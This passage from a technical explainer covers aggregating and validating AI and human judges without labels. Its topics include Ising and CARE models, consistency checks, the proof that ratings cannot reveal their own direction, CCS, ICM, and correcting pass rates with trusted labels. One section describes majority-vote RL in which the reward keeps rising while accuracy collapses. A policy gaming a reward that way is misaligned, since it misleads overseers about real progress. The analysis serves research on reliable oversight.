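| Simple majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
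| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising, same couplings for both classes | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising, different couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence between the judges improved the weighted vote by 6 to 10 points, which is strong evidence against treating them as independent. The evidence for letting the couplings between judges differ for good and bad answers is weaker. On the summary task, the estimated couplings were almost four times as strong for one class of summaries as for the other, but the model that allowed this difference did no better than the simpler one.

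### Separating quality from a shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on the answer's quality and on a few confounders, which are other properties, such as length or style, that influence several judges at once. It then tries to separate quality from the confounders without using correct labels.

It starts from the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the table of covariances between judges' scores. An entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. If a few hidden factors influence the judges, the matrix splits into two parts:

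$$\Theta = S - L$$

S describes direct links between particular judges, which might exist because one judge is a version of the other. Most judges have no such link, so S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. L describes the influence of the hidden factors and has low rank, so a few patterns across the panel account for the whole table. The algorithm searches for the S and L that best reproduce Θ, with separate penalties for non-zero entries in S and additional patterns in L.

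For numerical scores, the simpler version of the method, CARE-SVD, extracts the patterns from L and treats each one as a factor. This works if the factors differ in strength and influence the judges in sufficiently different ways. Otherwise, a mixture of quality and length can fit the scores as well as quality alone does. In the extreme case, every judge's score is the answer's true quality plus the same bonus for length. The sum then behaves like a single factor, and no analysis of the scores can separate quality from length.

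CARE-Tensor handles cases where quality and the confounder each have two values, so that an answer can be good or bad and, for example, long or short. The method uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then multiplies one score from each group, for every possible combination, and averages the products over all the answers:

$$E[X_1\otimes X_2\otimes X_3] = \sum_{q,c}\pi_{qc}\;\mu^{(1)}_{qc}\otimes\mu^{(2)}_{qc}\otimes\mu^{(3)}_{qc}$$

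X_1, X_2 and X_3 are the three groups' scores, and ⊗ means taking every product of one score from each group. For each of the four types of answer, π is its share of the data and μ contains the average scores it receives from a group. Many different sets of averages could produce the same products of two scores, but products of three usually fit only one set. The method can therefore recover the average scores for all four types if the groups' errors are independent within each type. In a simulation, assigning judges to groups at random increased the error more than tenfold.

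Neither calculation shows which factor is quality. CARE-SVD picks the strongest factor, assuming that judges respond more to quality than to anything else they share. CARE-Tensor uses the same factor to decide which two of the four types are good. If the judges respond more to a shared bias, both methods can treat that bias as quality.

Suppose ten judges each add 0.5 points for every unit of quality. Five of them also add 0.6 points for every unit of length, and the other five subtract 0.6. If the judges' remaining errors are independent and equally large, the strength of a factor depends on the sum of its squared effects, which is 10 × 0.5², or 2.5, for quality and 10 × 0.6², or 3.6, for length. A rule that assumes the strongest factor is quality would therefore weight the judges by their response to length. It would give positive weights to one half of the panel and negative weights to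 the other, so the quality effects would cancel and the answers would be ranked by length. A simple average would cancel the length effects and keep the quality effects.

Zhao and colleagues produced a similar failure in a simulation. Of the 36 sets of scores they used, 24 responded only to the confounder and 9 only to quality. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of judges and needed a small set of examples with trusted labels to tell which of the factors it separated was quality.

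The rule did better on real data. Zhao and colleagues found more than one usable factor in four of the six datasets that had numerical human ratings, and the strongest factor predicted the ratings best in all four. This suggests that quality often dominates the scores, but an overall result can hide a class of answers where it does not.

### Why CARE's gains look larger

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8%, which seems to contradict Kohli's finding that better ways of combining votes hardly help. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which was the judges' most common score. The 26.8% is from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated out of 10, where that baseline had an average error of 0.851 and CARE-SVD had 0.623. A simple average of the scores had an error of 0.686, and CARE-SVD's was 9.2% lower than that.

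The CARE study also used more varied judges, which had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, and some were almost useless. In one test, the estimated influence of quality on their scores ranged from about zero for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.80 for Mistral-7B. Ignoring the worst judges can improve such a panel considerably. Kohli's judges were larger and more alike, with error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, so reweighting them could help less. CARE-SVD also used numerical scores, which contain more information than the bare verdicts in Kohli's study.

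CARE also had some help from correct labels, because the researchers chose its settings by measuring performance on a labelled 15% of each dataset. A developer would also have to choose the right version. On the preference dataset SHP, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time and CARE-SVD only 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for a simple average.

Kohli did not run CARE, but argues that it would face the same limit because judges from the same developer are only slightly more correlated than judges from different developers. This argument is weak because a confounder such as length can influence judges from every developer. The Ising results also show that modelling dependence can help with larger judges. However, the main results in both the CARE and Ising studies compare their methods only with other ways of combining votes, so they do not show whether the combined verdict beats the best single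 judge, a test that Kohli's panel failed.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it gets fewer votes than its rival.

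Suppose raters compare two answers to a legal question. Answer A states a well-known rule, and answer B claims that the law has changed. B is right, but only 35% of raters know about the change.

| Raters who choose | Share | Confidence in their choice | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 65% | 76% | 84% |
| B (right) | 35% | 60% | 75% |

The 65% of raters who choose A are wrong, and weighting votes by confidence would not help, because they are also more confident than the raters who choose B. But raters predict on average that only 19% will choose B, and 35% do, so the rule correctly selects B.

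The figures follow from a simple model in which 90% of raters choose A if A is right, and 65% still choose it if B is right. Every rater knows these two percentages but not which answer is right, and before considering the question, each thinks A has a 70% chance of being right. Each then predicts that between 65% and 90% of raters will choose A, with a higher prediction the more likely they think A is to be right. Because B is right here, the actual share is 65%, which is lower than every prediction. If A were right, the share would be 90%, higher than every prediction. The rule therefore gives the right answer in both cases, as long as there are enough raters for the shares to be close to their expected values.

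This rule depends on demanding assumptions. Raters must vote and predict honestly, update their beliefs correctly and know how people would vote in each case. The votes must also contain some information, as in the example, where A wins either way but gets more votes when it is right. The rule can fail if raters share a blind spot without knowing that others have it. For instance, if 80% of raters prefer a flattering wrong answer but the average prediction is only 70%, the rule selects it.

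Language models could also predict how other judges will answer, but these predictions are useful only if the model knows how those judges behave. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe an adaptation by Ai and colleagues (2025) that replaces the predictions with statistics on how one model's answers relate to another's. Its main guarantees assume that these statistics are accurate and that the models err independently, so the guarantees do not cover judges that tend to make the same errors.

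## What consistency checks can and cannot show

A consistency check compares ratings only with other ratings, so a developer can run one without knowing any of the correct answers. A failed check proves that somebody made a mistake, but ratings can pass even if every one of them is wrong.

### Agreement, repetition, ranking and negation

The most common check is whether two raters agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

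$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. In this example both are 0.82, so kappa is 0. Raters who always agree have a kappa of 1.

Kappa can be high even when both raters are usually wrong. Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers shown in random order. Both have read the scale backwards, so each picks the worse answer on 98% of pairs, with independent slips on the rest. They agree on 96% of pairs, and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.92, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. Yet when these raters agree, they are almost always wrong. Two raters who are each right on 98% of pairs would get the same kappa. When errors are independent and both verdicts are equally common, kappa equals the product of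 reliabilities that the spectral method uses, so two inverted raters, whose reliabilities are both negative, get a positive kappa.

Repeating a question compares a rater's new verdict with their earlier one. If the rater makes random errors at a rate of *e*, the two verdicts differ only when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The same formula gives the chance that a judge contradicts itself by accepting both a statement and its negation, or by rejecting both.

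A transitivity check tests whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and each of the three comparisons flips independently with probability *e*. Two of the eight possible outcomes form a cycle and fail the check. One takes a single flip and has probability *e*(1 − *e*)², and the other takes two flips and has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The total probability of a cycle is *e*(1 − *e*).

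| Flip rate | Kappa between two such raters | Verdicts changed on repetition | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% | 9% |

None of these checks can distinguish a rater who is wrong 10% of the time from one who is wrong 90% of the time. They can also miss systematic errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer never changes a verdict, never produces a cycle, and agrees perfectly with anyone who follows the same rule.

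Cycles in pooled votes are weaker evidence of error than cycles in one person's votes. If three people rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, each person is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Real raters often fail these checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they chose three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

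Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that repetition cannot detect a consistent misreading of the criterion. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give stable ratings of the wrong quality.

### Why ratings cannot reveal their own direction

The top and bottom rows of the table match because of a symmetry that affects every consistency check. Let π be the share of answers that are good, and let *z* be the complete set of verdicts on one answer, from every rater and every repetition. The probability of seeing *z* is

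$$P(z) = \pi\,P(z \mid \text{good}) + (1-\pi)\,P(z \mid \text{bad})$$

Now imagine a reversed world in which every good answer is bad and every bad answer is good. The share of good answers becomes 1 − π. Raters give the same verdicts as before, so the verdicts that used to go to bad answers now go to good ones, and the other way round. In that world,

$$P'(z) = (1-\pi)\,P(z \mid \text{bad}) + \pi\,P(z \mid \text{good}) = P(z)$$

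Every possible set of verdicts is exactly as likely as before, but each rater's true-positive and false-positive rates have swapped. Every J has therefore changed sign, and a rater whose accuracy was *p* now has an accuracy of 1 − *p*.

Suppose 70% of answers are good and a rater accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The rater accepts 69% of answers overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). In the reversed case, 30% of answers are good and the rater accepts 20% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, so the rater again accepts 69% overall.

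The proof does not assume that raters err independently, so it also covers panels with shared errors. It extends to linked labels, such as rankings, if one reverses the whole list of correct labels at once. The spectral example, where two sets of accuracies fitted the three raters, was an instance of this result. Collecting more ratings does not help tell the two explanations apart, because the probabilities are identical under both.

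Local inversion makes the problem worse, because the reversal can apply to only one class of items. A dataset with ten classes has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the truth that fit the ratings equally well. Assuming that raters are right on average rules out many of these, but not the versions in which they are reliable on nine classes and inverted on the tenth. For example, the rater described earlier is right on only 20% of comparisons where the correct answer is unwelcome. If the flattering answers were correct instead, the same votes would make that rater right on 80% of them.

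Because the ratings are equally likely in both worlds, they don't change the odds between them. Someone who was 95% sure that the raters were sound should still be 95% sure after seeing the ratings. For simple sums or spelling, that prior confidence may be all a developer needs. Where it is lacking, a trusted label can help distinguish the two worlds. If a rater is right either 80% or 20% of the time on some class of items, a single match with a trusted label from that class multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four. The label provides much less information about other classes, where the rater's accuracy may differ.

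### The same problem when inferring goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) found a counterpart in the study of behaviour. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, they describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into actions. An observer sees only the actions. A fully rational agent takes the action with the highest reward. An anti-rational agent takes the one with the lowest. Reversing the goal as well makes them act alike:

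$$\arg\max_a R(a) = \arg\min_a\,\big(-R(a)\big)$$

A person who keeps choosing flattering answers might want flattery and choose it successfully, want honesty but choose wrongly every time, or have no relevant goal and choose out of habit. Observing more choices cannot show which explanation is correct, because all three predict the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not identify the person's goals. Turning a rational agent into an anti-rational one with the opposite goal takes only two minus signs, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. Most people would accept a description of someone with fairly sensible goals and some particular biases, but it is probably more complicated than either because it has to list the biases. People manage to infer one another's goals by making assumptions, such as that others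 usually dislike pain. An AI system that learns goals from human choices needs similar assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

### Searching for truth inside a model

Some methods go beyond checking consistency and use it as the training signal. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to read a language model's knowledge from its internal activations. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two copies, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the activations for each copy and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" copies or all the "No" copies, so that the added word matters less. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities for the two copies, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives the loss as

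$$(q_+ + q_- - 1)^2 + \min(q_+, q_-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and so do 0.1 and 0.9. Swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged, as expected from the proof above.

Researchers therefore use correct labels to decide which direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate, and later comparisons followed them. This is only a small amount of supervision, but the reported accuracy of CCS can then never fall below 50%, and a probe that had learned the exact opposite of the truth would get a perfect score.

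A more serious problem than direction is that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). The probe only has to give the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it does not, and do the opposite for the "No" copy. In their experiments, CCS sometimes learned whether a character in the prompt agreed with a statement instead of whether the statement was true. CCS beat ordinary prompting on average in its original tests, but those results do not guarantee that it found knowledge.

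### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) asks more of the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels D by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

The probability comes from a pre-trained language model and is high if the model, given all the other labelled examples, would predict label y_i for item x_i. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares this sum to a method from statistical physics that saves computation by using the probability of each part given the rest in place of the probability of the whole set.

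Finding the best set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, so that it does not settle on a set of labels just because no single step would improve it.

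ICM did very well. The table gives accuracy after training on its labels, compared with labels that the benchmarks treat as correct. The CCS figures use the better of the two directions.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |

On Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, ICM's labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for the original human labels. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model produced the scores, so this comparison could miss any bias the reward models share.

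These results are compatible with the proof because ICM uses more than the ratings. Its labels are the words "True" and "False", and the pre-trained model has learned how people use them. Swapping every "True" and "False" would leave the labels just as consistent, but the model would assign them a lower probability. ICM relies on the outside assumption that the model associates these words with the concept the developer wants.

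Wen and colleagues built a case where that assumption fails. They labelled a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing the model had learned about good poems would single out the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a more dangerous case, in which the data contains a feature that stands out more than truth. They took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one solution in each pair, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with the marked solution. In others, the marked solution had extra punctuation or a different verb tense. The marks carried no information about which solution was right, but performance still fell,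 most for the features that stood out most to the model.

The same problem appeared in the study's test on political statements, which were labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when prompted about accuracy. No method was reliable across all the study's tests, which also included questions with no factual answer and training sets made up mostly of correct examples. Combining several predictors or adding supervised training on easier questions helped only partly.

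The study used a substitute for ICM that takes less compute and relabels examples over several rounds. In earlier work, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. ICM might cope better, but its score is high for any concept that makes the labels easy to predict from one another, and political leaning does that very well.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can use consistency as a reward. The policy answers a question several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ied this method and several related ones that reward a model's confidence.

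If *p* is the share of responses that give the majority answer, and training continued until it had fully adapted to the current reward, the new odds would be

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, a share of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is right. In practice each update covers only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that the policy will end up always giving the original majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and every update increases its share.

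Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 maths problems, majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as correct labels, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run from the same study, the share of responses with the correct reward dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, the collapse still happened after about 1,000 steps. It happened sooner when more responses were sampled per question, which should make a vote more reliable.

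The high starting figure is misleading in itself. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose a policy gives 20 responses to a hard question:

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the most common answer (wrong) | 2 | 15 |
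| Responses with the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Responses with other wrong answers | 17 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Share of responses with the correct reward | 85% | 20% |
| J | −0.11 | −0.79 |

The reward is inverted on this question from the beginning, because it accepts some wrong responses and rejects the right one. The 17 scattered errors hide this at first. As the policy converges on the popular wrong answer, the average reward suggests steady progress, and only someone who has the correct answers can detect the error by measuring the accuracy of the rewards.

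Convergence on the original majority can explain at most part of the collapse. If every question kept its first majority answer, reward accuracy would level off at the share of questions where that answer was right. In many of the runs by He and colleagues it fell below 1%, so the majority answers must have become worse. A likely reason is that all the questions train the same network, and a policy can raise its reward on all of them by learning any response that it repeats reliably.

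Results with small datasets support this explanation. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but models trained on 512 or more did. The model trained on 32 problems also moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. In another run, nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong at the start, yet the model still improved on other maths tests. The labels contained almost no correct information, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had, as with the gains from random rewards described earlier.

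A model can lose the ability to solve some problems even when its average accuracy doesn't fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which majority-vote training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable for a model that could solve them before, and only 0.7% newly solvable, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

### What a disagreement proves

If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether an answer is correct, one of them is wrong. This leads to a simple guarantee. Let *d* be the share of answers on which they disagree, and e₁ and e₂ their error rates. Each disagreement contains exactly one error, so

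$$e_1 + e_2 \ge d$$

Two judges who disagree on 30% of answers cannot both be more than 85% accurate. This holds however their errors are related, and we can apply it without knowing the correct answers. The order-swap test applies the same logic to one judge's verdicts before and after the answers are swapped.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the idea to verdicts with more than two options. The user sets a requirement, such as that each judge must be right more than half the time on every kind of item. The method then checks, for every possible mix of correct answers, whether the judges' verdicts could meet the requirement. If no mix allows it, at least one judge must have fallen short, and the alarm goes off. The alarm cannot show which judge fell short, and it does not go off when judges agree on the same wrong answers.

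The paper's own example shows how much an alarm of this kind can miss. GPT-4 and a human panel each judged 25 comparisons as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would put both above 50% on all three verdicts. But the published counts do allow one, with 6 wins for A, 14 for B and 5 ties:

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right on | 5 of 6 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 5 |
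| Human panel right on | 4 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The alarm should therefore not have gone off. But both raters failed the requirement when measured against the votes of human experts. GPT-4 was right on only one of the four comparisons that the experts gave to A, and the panel was right on only one of seven ties. The alarm's logic is still sound, because it can never go off for a panel that meets the requirement. But raters can fall well short of the requirement without setting it off, as long as they would meet the requirement under some possible answer key.

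An alarm may also mean that the questions have no single right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that a proposed answer key can be wrong, and suggests treating it as one more rater. If adding the key sets off the alarm, the key or the judges could be wrong.

### Are consistent raters more often right?

Developers often drop raters who contradict themselves, and this can change the data considerably. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, so inconsistency was not just noise around a shared opinion.

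This result does not show that the stricter ratings were better. The dataset has no correct harm ratings for comparison, and by the reversal argument, consistency cannot replace them. Part of the link could also come from the scale. The study counts two ratings as inconsistent if they are at least 15 points apart, so someone who rates almost everything above 85, or almost everything below 15, can rarely be inconsistent. This would explain the direction of the result only if very high ratings are more common than very low ones.

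Filtering out raters who contradict themselves helps when raters are better than chance and make only random errors. A rater who errs with probability *e* changes their verdict on a repeated question with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which rises with *e* up to 50%, so the more consistent raters are also more accurate. When errors are systematic, filtering can remove the wrong people. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and errs at random, while another always picks the longer answer and is right 60% of the time. On repeated questions, the first changes 18% of verdicts and the second changes none, so a filter based on consistency would drop the more accurate rater.

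Wen and colleagues asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The labels contained no contradictions, but only 60% were right on the test questions, where guessing would give 50%. ICM reached 80% on the same task.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models. They also found that annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer cannot use these traits to select consistent annotators in advance. A direct test would give all the annotators some questions with known answers, then compare the accuracy of the annotators a filter would keep with the accuracy of those it would drop. The comparison would have to be made separately for each kind of question, because a good overall average could hide inverted judgements on one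 kind.

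## Measuring and correcting a judge with trusted labels

Ratings alone cannot show whether a rater favours good answers or bad ones. To find out, a developer has to compare some of the rater's verdicts with trusted labels. Whether a few hundred labels are enough depends on which items they cover and how far the rater's accuracy is from chance.

### Building a trusted set

A developer can mix questions with known answers into a rater's ordinary work. These have to stay hidden, because a person who recognises a test may take more care over it, and a published test may be in an AI judge's training data. The errors in them should also resemble those the rater meets in practice. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) made bad answers by changing numbers in correct maths solutions and adding bugs to correct programs. This produces many bad answers with little effort,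 but a judge may detect planted errors more or less often than it detects a policy's own mistakes.

Experts can instead re-rate a sample of items the rater has already judged, but they should not see the rater's verdicts first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The paper acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which pulls them towards agreeing with it. For the database queries described earlier, Zhu and Kang had one researcher propose each correction, another verify it, and a third settle any conflicts.

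A random sample contains few examples of a rare class, so it reveals little about how a rater judges that class. The earlier rater is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons but on only 20% of those where the correct answer is unwelcome. Twenty trusted labels on unwelcome comparisons would probably be enough to detect the inversion, because this rater would get five or fewer right about 80% of the time, while a rater guessing at random would do so only 2% of the time. But these comparisons make up a tenth of the data, so a random sample needs about 200 labels to include 20 of them. If they were one in a hundred, it would need about 2,000.

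Sampling by class avoids this problem. The developer sorts items by properties such as topic, length or whether the correct answer is unwelcome, then labels a fixed number from each class. The developer then weights each class by its real share of the data to recover the overall accuracy. This works only for classes that the developer has thought to separate.

The trusted source may also share the rater's bias. Suppose the experts and the rater each choose correctly on only 20% of comparisons involving unwelcome truths, and their errors on these comparisons are independent. They will agree on 68% of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so the inverted rater will look moderately reliable. A good rater who is right 95% of the time would agree with the experts on only 23% and look inverted. More labels from the same experts would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Better labels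 come from methods that don't depend on the impression an answer makes, such as running the program, checking the calculation or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true.

### How many labels it takes to estimate J

Suppose a developer has trusted labels for 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, and a judge accepts 62 of the good and 48 of the bad. The estimate of J is 0.62 − 0.48, or 0.14. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both rates:

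$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.00 to 0.28, so the judge might retain anywhere from almost none to more than a quarter of a perfect judge's signal.

Narrowing this interval to ±0.05 takes about 1,500 labels, half on good answers and half on bad ones. Getting the same precision in each of ten classes takes 15,000. With ten separate 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value. Raising each interval's confidence level to allow for this, while keeping its width at ±0.05, roughly doubles the total to 31,000.

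Finding the direction of a strong bias takes far fewer labels. The table shows roughly how many labels, half good and half bad, a developer needs in one class for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | −0.30 | 80 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.10 | 770 |
| 50% | 55% | −0.05 | 3,100 |

Halving the size of J roughly quadruples the number of trusted labels needed to detect it. A developer with a limited number of labels can therefore screen many classes for severe inversion, but will miss slight inversions in most of them.

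### Calibration and direction

Many judges give a probability with each verdict. A judge is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), a developer sorts N predictions into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\big|$$

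Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, predicted_b is their average probability, and observed_b is how often the predicted outcome occurred. For reward models, Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, so that the predictions cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

A judge can be well calibrated but useless, as when it gives 50% to every randomly ordered pair and so has zero calibration error. Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the training labels reduced the calibration error of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback from 0.183 to 0.086. Flipping labels pulls the model's probabilities towards 50%, which can make an overconfident model better calibrated but less informative.

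Good overall calibration can also hide a local inversion. If the earlier rater reported 87.5% confidence in every verdict, the overall calibration error would be zero, because 87.5% of the verdicts are right. But the error would be 0.075 on ordinary comparisons and 0.675 on unwelcome truths.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the judge's log-odds *s* by a positive number T, so the new probability is σ(s/T). A large T makes the judge less confident and a small T makes it more confident, but neither changes which answer it prefers. Suppose an inverted judge gives a probability of 80% to answers that are better only 20% of the time. Its log-odds are 1.39, and even a very large T only brings the probability down to about 50%.

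A logistic fit with a free slope can also reverse a judge's verdicts. It uses trusted labels to choose *a* and *b* in σ(as + b). For this judge, it would give *a* = −1 and *b* = 0, which turns 80% into the correct 20%.

This freedom is risky when labels are scarce, because the slope can come out negative by chance and reverse the verdicts of a slightly useful judge. A single slope also cannot correct a local inversion. For the earlier rater with 87.5% confidence throughout, a single fit to all comparisons gives a slope of 1, which changes nothing. Fitting the two classes separately gives slopes of 1.51 for ordinary comparisons and −0.71 for unwelcome truths.

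### Correcting a measured pass rate

Developers often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's answers are good. If the true share is θ, the earlier formula for the average reward gives the share *p* of all answers that the judge accepts:

$$p = \text{FPR} + J\theta$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for AI judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

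*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A model with 30% good answers would get a pass rate of 48%, and one with 90% good answers would get 84%. These raw rates overstate the weaker model's quality and understate the stronger one's. Correcting for the judge's error rates recovers the true values of 30% and 90%.

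The correction is much less useful for the judge with a J of 0.14. If it accepts 55% of a model's answers, the formula gives (0.55 − 0.48)/0.14, or 0.50. But with 100 labels behind each rate, errors of 3 points in the rates are unremarkable, and they move the result a long way:

| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 48% | 50% |
| 62% | 45% | 59% |
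| 62% | 51% | 36% |
| 59% | 45% | 71% |
| 65% | 51% | 29% |

The 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 99%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The result can even be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had labels for only three titles outside one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

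The correction is practical with a strong judge and a reasonable number of labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, which gives a J of 0.84. The study calculated a 95% interval by redrawing its sample of papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, applying the formula each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results.

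The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates on the trusted set hold for the rest of the data, which was 65,704 pairs in that study. Local inversion breaks this assumption. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones on ordinary questions, but 20% of good answers and 80% of bad ones on the tenth of questions with unwelcome answers. In a trusted set where half the answers to each kind of question are good, the judge accepts 83% of good answers and 17% of bad ones overall.

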